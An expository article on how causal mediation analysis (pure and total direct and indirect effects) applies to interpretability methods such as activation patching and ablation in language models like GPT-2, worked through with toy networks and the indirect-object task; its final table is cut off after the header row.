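# What is held fixed: direct and indirect effects in neural network interpretability

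## How a network is treated as a causal model, and the kinds of direct and indirect effect

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to answer questions about people, such as how much of a drug's effect comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin that patients take for the headaches it causes. Since 2020, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal computations, have applied it to language models. The input text corresponds to the drug, a component inside the network corresponds to the aspirin, and the model's prediction is the outcome.

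The tools of causal analysis carry over easily to neural networks, since anyone with the weights can rerun a network as often as they like. The vocabulary is more confusing, because "direct effect" and "indirect effect" each refer to several quantities, which differ in what the researcher holds fixed while something else varies. Two people can measure the indirect effect of the same component on the same pair of prompts and get 1 and 4, and both can be correct. Understanding why requires knowing what can be held fixed inside a language model.

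### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, the vector has 768 entries. The vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Each layer then computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. The standard description of transformers in these terms goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

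Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in mediation analysis, information from the input can also reach the output by bypassing whichever activation a researcher singles out.

*Attention heads* are the parts that move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head does two separable things. Its *attention pattern* is a table of weights, one for each pair of positions, which fixes how much the head draws on each earlier position. The head computes these weights by comparing a query vector from the receiving position with a key vector from each source position. Its *value path* fixes what the head copies from the positions it draws on. In symbols, the output at position i is

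Σⱼ pattern(i, j) · W_OV · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the (normalized) residual stream at position j and W_OV is a fixed matrix of weights. The input text enters this formula twice, once through the pattern and once through xⱼ, and the formula multiplies the two together. If a researcher fixes the pattern, what remains is linear in xⱼ. Several methods depend on exactly this.

*MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. They multiply the position's vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are what people usually mean by a transformer's neurons.

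GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP, and once more at the end. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (the *normalization denominator*), and then applies a learned rescaling. The denominator depends on the whole vector, so a component that adds something large to the stream shrinks every other component's share of it. After the final normalization, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's probabilities.

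### A running example: the indirect-object task

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one small grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They measured the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For the contrasting input, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but leaves no single name as the right answer.

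They attributed the behavior to 26 heads in seven groups:

- *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has already occurred. *Induction heads* detect the same thing by another route, with help from *previous token heads*, which copy information about a name onto the token after it.
- *S-inhibition heads* pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from the repeated name.
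- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name mover heads* push against the name they attend to. *Backup name mover heads* mostly stay idle and start copying the name when a researcher disables the regular name movers.

Papers refer to heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so the three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

The task shows why it matters to separate a head's attention pattern from its value path. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, which changes where the name movers attend but not what they copy. A researcher who keeps the name movers' attention pattern fixed while changing an S-inhibition head therefore blocks the main route by which that head affects the output, and will measure a small effect. The measurement would be correct, but it isn't what most readers have in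 mind when they ask whether the S-inhibition head matters.

### The forward pass as a set of structural equations

In the structural approach to causality, a causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable gets its value from its direct causes. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write the simplest mediation model as

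A := f_A(ε_A)
M := f_M(A, ε_M)
Y := f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

with A the treatment, M the mediator, Y the outcome, and each ε standing for unobserved background factors. An intervention deletes one equation, puts a constant in its place, and leaves the other equations alone. Setting M to m, for instance, makes the second line M := m, and the third line then computes Y from A and m.

A forward pass already has the form of a causal model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the activations of layer l as a function of those of layer l − 1, starting from the input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, go further and say that the computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from inputs to outputs.

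In a medical study, the epidemiologist does not know the functions f and never sees the background terms. In a network with fixed weights, the functions are known because they are written in code. No background term remains for a given prompt, because the same prompt always gives the same logits (up to numerical noise in the hardware). An intervention takes one more forward pass. These differences change the status of cross-world independence, an assumption that statisticians have debated for decades and that concerns quantities no study of people can observe together.

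The researcher chooses what counts as a node in the causal graph. A node can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a group of these, and Mueller and colleagues organize their survey around this choice. It can also be part of a head, such as its attention pattern alone, so "the effect through head 9.9" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies whether the mediator is the head's output or only its pattern.

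Three terms from statistics help separate questions from procedures. An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure. An *estimator* is the procedure that approximates it from data. An estimand is *identifiable* if the available evidence and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the activations at some layer predict well whether a model will refuse a request, and the estimand is how the refusal rate would change if someone set those activations to a different value. The prediction does not identify this estimand, because an earlier layer might encode something that drives both the activations and the refusal. Setting the activations and rerunning the model would show whether the activations themselves affect refusal.

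For a single prompt pair, getting from estimand to estimate is often trivial in a network, because running the model and subtracting two numbers gives an exact result. For a population of prompts, averaging over a sample of a few hundred adds only ordinary sampling error. Choosing the estimand, which comes before any computation, is harder. A result can be exact even when the estimand is the wrong one, and running more prompts will not reveal the mistake.

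### Four runs, and the effects between them

Let a be the *clean* input, the prompt that elicits the behavior, and a' the *corrupted* input, the contrasting prompt used as a baseline. Y is one number computed from the output, such as the logit difference. M is the mediator, such as one attention head's output, and M(a) is its value when the input is a.

The central notion is the *nested counterfactual* Y(a, M(a')), which is the output when the input is a but the mediator has the value it would take under a'. In a medical study, this would be the recovery of a treated patient who takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without treatment. In a network, it is computed by running the model on a', saving the head's output, and then running the model on a with the saved output replacing the head's own. When the two inputs are the same, this replacement changes nothing, so Y(a, M(a)) equals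 Y(a).

Two inputs and two mediator values make four runs, and every effect with "pure" or "total" in its name is a difference between two of them. A toy network with one mediator makes this concrete:

M = 1 + A
Y = A + M + 3AM

The mediator is 2 on the clean input, A = 1, and 1 on the corrupted input, A = 0. The clean run gives Y = 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, and the corrupted run gives Y = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Putting the clean mediator into the corrupted run gives Y(a', M(a)) = 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, and putting the corrupted mediator into the clean run gives Y(a, M(a')) = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

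| Effect | Definition | Held fixed | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | nothing | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | input, at a' | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | input, at a | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | mediator, at M(a') | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Mediated interaction | total indirect − pure indirect | (a difference of two effects) | 4 − 1 = 3 |
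| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | mediator, at a chosen m | 1 + 3m |

Switching the mediator M from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 on the corrupted input (A = 0) and by 4 on the clean input (A = 1). The difference comes from the product term 3AM, which is zero when A is 0 and adds 3 for each unit of M when A is 1. These two cases correspond to the two researchers described at the beginning.

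The effects fit together in a simple way. Add and subtract Y(a, M(a')) in the total effect:

Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')]

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure direct effect. By definition the total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, and therefore

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

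or 8 = 4 + 1 + 3 in the toy network. No assumption of linearity went into this. It holds for any function, because it is only bookkeeping with four numbers. Written out, the mediated interaction is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a'), and it is zero when the contributions of the mediator and of everything around it simply add up.

Arithmetically, the interaction can be counted with either the indirect or the direct effect. Adding it to the pure indirect effect gives the total indirect effect, as in the table. Adding it to the pure direct effect gives what Steen and Vansteelandt list as the total direct effect, here 7. This and the pure indirect effect of 1 also sum to the total effect of 8.

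Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use two medical examples to distinguish pure mediation from mediated interaction. High radiation exposure damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even after the radiation stops. This is pure mediation, because the mediator causes the outcome whether or not the exposure continues. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops and can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. This is mediated interaction, because the outcome requires the mediator and the exposure together. Many components of a network probably resemble the second case, since what one head adds to the residual stream is useful only if later heads are in a state to use it.

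In the extreme case, the whole effect comes from the interaction between treatment and mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug (A) activates a protein (M), and the two attack the disease together but are useless alone. With M = A and Y = AM, the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both 0, while the total effect and the total indirect effect are both 1. The protein therefore carries none of the drug's effect if measured by the pure indirect effect, and all of it if measured by the total indirect effect.

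### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" is used for both the pure and the total indirect effect, so readers cannot always tell which one a paper uses. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, keeps the input at its baseline and switches only the mediator, which gives the pure indirect effect. Steen and Vansteelandt keep the treatment on and define the natural indirect effect as Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)), which is the total indirect effect. They credit Pearl only with the name and write that he adopted an existing definition, although his own paper defines the pure indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also defines it with the treatment on, but adds that one could equally define it with the treatment off. In interpretability, Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the name for the total indirect effect and explain the conflict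 with Pearl's usage in a footnote.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the older terms "pure" and "total" in 1992, as Steen and Vansteelandt recount. These terms are unambiguous, so from here on *pure indirect effect* means the effect of switching the mediator on the corrupted input, *total indirect effect* means the effect of switching it on the clean input, and *pure direct effect* means what Pearl calls the natural direct effect.

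The total indirect effect of a change is the pure indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign flipped. This follows from Pearl's proof that the total effect of going from a' to a equals the pure direct effect of that change minus the pure indirect effect of going from a to a'. In the toy network, starting at A = 1 and switching only the mediator back to 1 takes the output from 9 to 5, a change of −4, so the total indirect effect is 4. The difference between the two indirect effects therefore comes down to which prompt counts as the baseline. In interpretability that choice is usually a matter of convention, because a pair of prompts often has no equivalent of a patient's natural untreated state.

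The survey by Mueller and colleagues gives a general definition of an indirect effect, which compares a normal run on an input x with a run on the same x in which the experimenter sets the mediator to some other value. If x is the clean prompt and the other value comes from the corrupted one, this is the total indirect effect. If x is the corrupted prompt and the other value comes from the clean one, it is the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed.

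### Controlled and pure direct effects

Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect by the value at which the mediator is held while the input changes. The *controlled* direct effect is prescriptive: the experimenter gives every patient the same dose m of aspirin, the mediator, and compares treated with untreated patients. The *pure* direct effect is descriptive and keeps each patient at the dose he would have taken without treatment.

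Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a treatment that works only in the presence of aspirin. The pure direct effect of the treatment on him is zero, because he takes no aspirin when untreated and the treatment has no effect without it, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

In the toy network, the controlled direct effect at m is (1 + m + 3m) − m, which is 1 + 3m. Setting the mediator to 0 gives 1. Setting it to 1 gives 4, which is also the pure direct effect, and this is no accident. For one prompt pair in a deterministic network, M(a') is simply a number that the experimenter can look up. Choose it as m and the controlled direct effect becomes

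Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a')) = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

which is the definition of the pure direct effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same result in other terms. The pure direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at a reference level m plus a "reference interaction", which measures how the direct effect changes as the mediator moves from m to M(a'). If m already is M(a'), there is no move and the term is zero. With m = 0 in the toy network the reference interaction is 3, and 1 + 3 = 4.

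The distinction therefore makes no difference on a single prompt, provided the experimenter uses that prompt's own corrupted value. It matters when a study averages over prompts and uses one common m. Suppose a second prompt pair has M = 3 + A, with the same equation for Y. Its corrupted mediator value is 3, so its pure direct effect is 1 + 3·3 = 10. The first pair's effect is 4, so the average is 7. A common setting of m = 0 gives 1 for both pairs, and m = 1 gives 4. Setting m to the mean of the two corrupted values, 2, gives 7, which is the correct average but wrong for each pair. Even that match depends on the controlled effect being linear in m. If the 3AM term were 3AM², the pure direct effects would be 4 and 28, with an average of 16, but m = 2 would give 13.

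Pearl states that, in simple models without confounding, the average pure direct effect is a weighted average of controlled direct effects, with each mediator value weighted by how often it occurs at baseline. Fixing the mediator at one common value m replaces that whole distribution with a single value.

Some interpretability researchers set a mediator to the same value, m, across many prompts. When Wang and colleagues knock out an attention head at some position, they replace its output with its mean over three-name sentences from the same template, so all prompts in a template share one m. They had tried setting outputs to zero and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Replacing the output with the mean fixes the mediator as a controlled direct effect requires, but measuring that effect also requires comparing two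 inputs while the mediator is held at m.

Controlled indirect effects do not exist. Holding the mediator constant blocks the route through it, but, as Pearl points out, no variable can be held constant to block only the direct route. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not reliably isolate the indirect effect either. If M is always 1 and Y = AM, the total effect of A is 1 and the controlled direct effect at m = 0 is 0. The difference is 1, even though M never changes and so none of A's effect passes through it. Nested counterfactuals solve the problem by changing the value of A that the mediator receives, which is why their cumbersome notation is worth using.

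### Effects along chosen paths

When a network has many components, dividing paths into those "through M" and those "around M" is often too coarse. A head in an early layer can affect the logits directly through the residual stream, or through any later head or MLP that takes its output as input. A *path-specific effect* is the effect carried by a chosen set of paths while all other paths keep their baseline values.

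Pearl's construction works on the arrows of the graph instead of the variables. Consider a graph with two mediators, where A affects both M₁ and M₂, M₁ affects M₂, and both mediators affect Y. To isolate the path A → M₁ → M₂ → Y, we evaluate the equations one at a time, using the clean value for arrows on the path and the corrupted value for all others. M₁ is computed from the clean input, M₂ from the clean M₁ and the corrupted input, and Y from the resulting M₂ and the corrupted M₁. The effect is the resulting value of Y minus Y(a').

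Suppose M₁ = A, M₂ = A + 2M₁ and Y = M₁ + M₂. The total effect on Y of changing A from 0 to 1 is 4. The effect along the path through both mediators, A → M₁ → M₂ → Y, is 2: M₂ receives A = 0 and M₁ = 1, so it equals 2, and Y receives M₂ = 2 and M₁ = 0, so it also equals 2. The effects along A → M₁ → Y and A → M₂ → Y are 1 each. The three path effects sum to the total effect here because the network is linear, but in general they need not.

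M₁ has two values at once in this calculation, since M₂ receives it as 1 and Y receives it as 0. No input could produce this. An experimenter can do it in a network by passing different copies of the activation to M₂ and Y, but with people it causes serious difficulty.

Effects along chosen paths can also be pure or total. Steen and Vansteelandt define a pure version, which switches the chosen paths on with everything else at baseline, and a total version, which compares the full effect with the effect that remains when the chosen paths are switched off. The phrase "the direct path from this head to the logits" therefore does not specify the state of the rest of the network.

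### How mediation analysis reached language models

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this framework into the study of language models. At the time, researchers often trained small classifiers to detect whether an activation encoded some property, but this didn't show that the model used it. They also tested models' behavior on constructed sentences without examining the models' internals. Mediation analysis could connect internal activations to behavior. Zhao and Hastie had already applied it to black-box models on simple datasets, but they used only total and controlled direct effects. Vig and colleagues argued that studying internal components requires Pearl's natural effects.

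They studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns about 3.1% probability to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in place and gave a chosen neuron the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and kept the neuron at the value it had with "nurse".

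With "nurse" as the baseline a', these are the pure indirect and pure direct effects, on a ratio scale. The baseline here is the prompt that shows the bias, but papers on other tasks mostly call the prompt that shows the behavior the clean one. Under that labeling, the same swap corresponds to the total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

They repeated the analysis on attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The mediator for each head was its attention weights alone, while its values still depended on the input. Their head effects are therefore a different estimand from those in later studies that replace a head's entire output, even though both are called the effect of a head.

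The effects were concentrated in a small share of GPT-2 small's components. Intervening on 10 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and intervening on about 4% of neurons matched the effect of intervening on all of them. For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. This surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so nonlinear, and it requires the mediated interaction to be close to zero.

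Vig and colleagues explicitly distinguished a network from a clinical trial. Researchers cannot observe how a patient who took one drug would have responded to another, a limit known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Much of the mediation literature deals with the assumptions needed to get around that limit. With a network, researchers can run the same sentence through the same model under every intervention they want to test, so Vig and colleagues could compute their effects by running the model again. They took an activation from one run and inserted it into another, an operation that later became the field's standard tool under the name activation patching.

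## Replacing one activation: which effect activation patching measures

Activation patching takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these the source run and the destination run. The destination run recomputes everything after the patched component. The effect that the experiment estimates depends on which prompt is used for the source run and which for the destination run.

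### Noising and denoising

*Noising* puts a corrupted activation into a clean run:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input a' and store the component's output, M(a').
2. Run it on the clean input a and record Y(a).
3. Run it on a again, overwrite the component's output with M(a'), and record Y(a, M(a')).
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2.

The difference, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), is the total indirect effect, 4 in the toy network.

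*Denoising* swaps the roles of the two prompts. The experimenter stores M(a) from the clean run, records Y(a') from the corrupted run, and repeats the corrupted run with M(a) patched in. The difference, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), is the pure indirect effect, which is 1 in the toy network.

Both effects cover every route into the component and every route out of it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron produces "Prize" from the two words together. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding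 breaks the completion.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give opposite results. If the output requires both of two components, denoising either one has no effect and noising either one has the full effect. If either component is enough on its own, as with a head that has a backup, the results are reversed.

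Papers name these operations inconsistently, so the formula for the subtraction is a safer guide than the label to which effect was measured. Other names include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on Google's Gemma-2-27B that are noising in the sense used here and labels the result the natural indirect effect, but it uses "noising" only for adding random noise.

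### Causal tracing with Gaussian noise

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL processes facts. The method is denoising with an unusual corrupted input. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the experimenter stores the activations from an ordinary run, then adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and runs the model again. A third run repeats the noised run but restores a stored activation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

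With the same noise in both runs, the difference between the restored run and the noised run is a pure indirect effect. The baseline a' is a random set of vectors that corresponds to no sentence, so the estimand is an average over noise draws and depends on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore. A noised prompt also has no correct answer of its own, so to compute a logit difference, Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from a second, ordinary prompt.

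### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation on a single prompt uses only the clean input, with no corrupted run. The experimenter sets the component's output to a chosen value m and computes Y(a) − Y(a, m). In *zero ablation*, m is zero, and in *mean ablation*, m is the component's average output over some set of prompts.

In the toy network, setting M to 0 on the clean input gives Y = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so the zero-ablation effect is 9 − 1 = 8. If M's average is 1.5, halfway between its clean and corrupted values, mean ablation gives Y = 1 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 7, so the effect is 9 − 7 = 2. The zero-ablation effect equals the total effect only because Y(1, 0) and Y(0, 1) both happen to be 1.

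Each number measures how much the output on one prompt depends on the mediator keeping its own value instead of being set to m. Neither is a controlled direct effect, which compares the ablated network's outputs between the two inputs. In the toy network, the controlled direct effect is 1 at m = 0 and 5.5 at m = 1.5.

The drops that ablation causes on the two inputs are still related to the controlled direct effect:

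[Y(a) − Y(a, m)] − [Y(a') − Y(a', m)] = total effect − controlled direct effect at m

For zero ablation in the toy network, both sides equal 8 − 1. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, calls the right side the "portion eliminated", the part of the total effect that would disappear if everyone's mediator were set to m. He notes that it is useful for policy but isn't an indirect effect. An ablation study that uses only clean prompts measures the first bracket but not the second.

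The choice of m can dominate the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. It deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, and it can "spoof" later components by feeding them information that is wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the average damage over random replacements can't be lower than the damage from the best single one.

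Li and Janson tried this on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. They reason that most of the effect measured by zero ablation is harm done by the zero itself. Their method's result still depends on m, but the method chooses m specifically to measure how well the model could do without the component's information.

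### Resample ablation as a random draw

*Resample ablation* replaces an activation with the same component's activation on an unrelated prompt. Some papers also use the term for noising with a matched prompt. Resample ablation has a close counterpart in statistics, which is easier to see once each prompt pair has an index.

For pair i, noising computes Yᵢ(a, Mᵢ(a')), with the replacement taken from the prompt's own corrupted partner. Resampling computes Yᵢ(a, Mⱼ(a')), where j is a pair picked at random without regard to i. Averaged over both i and j, this is

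E[Y(a, G(a'))]

where G(a') is a random draw from the distribution of M(a') across prompts, independent of the prompt that receives it. Miles defines *randomized interventional effects* with the same quantity. A patient in such an analysis gets a dose of aspirin drawn at random from the doses that untreated patients would take, instead of the dose that he himself would have taken.

The randomized indirect effect, as *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) writes it, is E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))]. Both terms use random draws. Resample ablation usually starts from the untouched clean run, which adds a term:

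E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, G(a'))] = {E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, G(a))]} + {E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))]}

The first bracket is the effect of giving each clean prompt an activation from some other clean prompt. The second is the randomized indirect effect. To isolate the second, an experimenter needs additional runs with replacements drawn from clean prompts. Li and Janson's version of resample ablation draws replacements from the same distribution as the prompts under study, so it measures only the first bracket and does not compare clean and corrupted inputs.

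Drawing replacements at random can produce an average effect even when every prompt pair's own effect is zero. Suppose that in half of all prompt pairs, a component outputs 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, but no later component uses its output, and Y is always 1. In the other half, the component outputs 0 on both prompts, and Y = 1 − M. Noising with matched partners gives zero for every pair. With random corrupted replacements, half of the second group receive a 1 and drop from Y = 1 to Y = 0, so the average effect is ¼. Because all clean activations are 0, the first bracket is zero and the whole ¼ is a randomized indirect effect.

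Miles proposes a "sharp null criterion", which requires a measure of mediation to be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect, and shows that randomized effects fail it without stronger assumptions. Drawing replacements from similar prompts can help. In the example, the effect returns to zero if each prompt receives activations only from its own group. When the only permitted source is the prompt's own partner, G(a') is M(a') and resampling becomes noising.

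Resampling and mean ablation agree when the output is linear in the mediator. In the toy network, suppose the mediator is resampled on the clean input as 1 or 2 with equal probability. The outputs are 5 and 9, which average 7, so the effect is 9 − 7 = 2. Mean ablation at 1.5 gives the same effect. If 3AM is replaced with 3AM², the clean output becomes 15, and the effect is 15 − 9.25 = 5.75 under mean ablation but 15 − 10 = 5 under resampling.

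An experimenter can also measure a direct effect with random draws, by running both inputs with activations drawn from the same distribution and subtracting one output from the other. The result is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs in that distribution. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, call effects of this type generalized direct effects. A controlled direct effect is the special case in which the distribution has a single value.

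Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, build random draws into training. Their network computes its output from one vector per concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft controller. To test an absent concept, they draw its vector from a learned distribution of what that vector would be if the concept were present, and leave the other concepts at their actual values. They also switch on one concept at a time with all the others at zero. When concepts interact, the two edits can give different effects for the same concept. The training objective penalizes contributions that are not additive.

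### The output metric is part of the estimand

Every effect so far is a difference in Y, which the researcher chooses, and a different choice changes more than the units. Suppose only two names are possible answers, and the logit difference between them is −4 on the corrupted prompt. The mediator's clean value adds 2 to this difference, and the rest of the network's clean state adds 4.

| Run | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name |
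|---|---|---|
| Y(a') | −4 | 0.018 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | −2 | 0.119 |
| Y(a, M(a')) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Y(a) | 2 | 0.881 |

Measured in logits, noising and denoising both give 2, and the mediated interaction is zero. Measured in probabilities, denoising gives 0.10 and noising gives 0.38, so the interaction is 0.28. Since the network is the same in both columns, this interaction comes entirely from the nonlinear conversion of logits into probabilities.

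Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because, apart from the final normalization, it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. By contrast, they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. In denoising, the logit difference can mislead because the corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit, which looks like a partial restoration.

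Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detecting a head was two standard deviations from the mean effect, or about −0.027 on the negative side. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so they detected it with logit difference but not with probability. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither negative name mover with probability.

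What activation patching measures also depends on which answers the metric tracks. In one experiment, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* patches activations from a prompt that lists places with their countries' calling codes and ends with Oshawa, a Canadian city, into a prompt that lists places with capitals and ends with Florence. The metric tracks "Ottawa", which answers neither prompt. Ottawa is the right answer only if the patched heads carry the country but not the type of answer. In one such set of experiments, patching a single pair of heads moved this kind of mixed answer into the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, from an original rank typically in the hundreds or thousands. If the metric instead tracked the source prompt's own answer, Canada's calling code, the same patched runs would measure whether the heads also carry the type of answer.

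Many papers also normalize the effect. Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which expresses it as a share of the total effect. The Gemma experiments divide the noising effect by the clean logit difference instead, so a score of 1 means that the patch erased the model's preference, not that the component carried the whole effect of the prompt change.

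### How far conclusions shift

The choice of corruption changed Zhang and Nanda's results substantially. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Gaussian noise produced a clear peak in the importance of GPT-2 XL's MLPs around layer 16. Replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", lowered the peak by a factor of two to five.

On the indirect-object task, patching identified different heads under noise than under name replacement, whichever metric was used. Head 0.10 helps with the task but got a negative score under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. The name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but under noise they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the repeated name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after name replacement, but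 only about half of it after noise.

The result also depends on which word the experimenter corrupts. When the second "John" was corrupted, no combination of methods detected more than one of the three name movers, but corrupting the first two names revealed all three under almost every method. The definitions predict this, because a patch can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts.

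More recent work finds the same dependence for noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by noising effect. Induction head 5.5 ranked second when the corruption used three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the corruption swapped the two names. The agreement between noising and denoising rankings also changed.

The most detailed evidence on ablation comes from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which re-tested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference survived. The original method, mean ablation of whole heads at specific positions, had given 87%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%. Resampling whole heads instead of mean-ablating them lowered the score, as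 did ablating at every position instead of specific ones. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave much higher scores than computing one percentage from the average logit differences.

Miller and colleagues also found a case in which the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had tested three search algorithms that used resampling, but it compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, and none matched it perfectly. Miller and colleagues'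 versions of the same algorithms scored perfectly against the resampling circuit.

Mean ablation and replacement from real prompts may often support similar conclusions, but zero ablation is a poor substitute for either. Li and Janson compared rankings of components on the indirect-object task with the ranking from matched prompts that had different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resampling. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied pairs of early MLPs in a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year. Mean ablation and replacement from a matched prompt gave the same sign for all six pairs, with sizes such as −0.286 and −0.282.

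In each operation below, the components after the patched one recompute freely. The toy values come from the single prompt pair used throughout, so the resampling rows have only one possible draw for each input.

| Operation | Subtraction | Held fixed | Estimand | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
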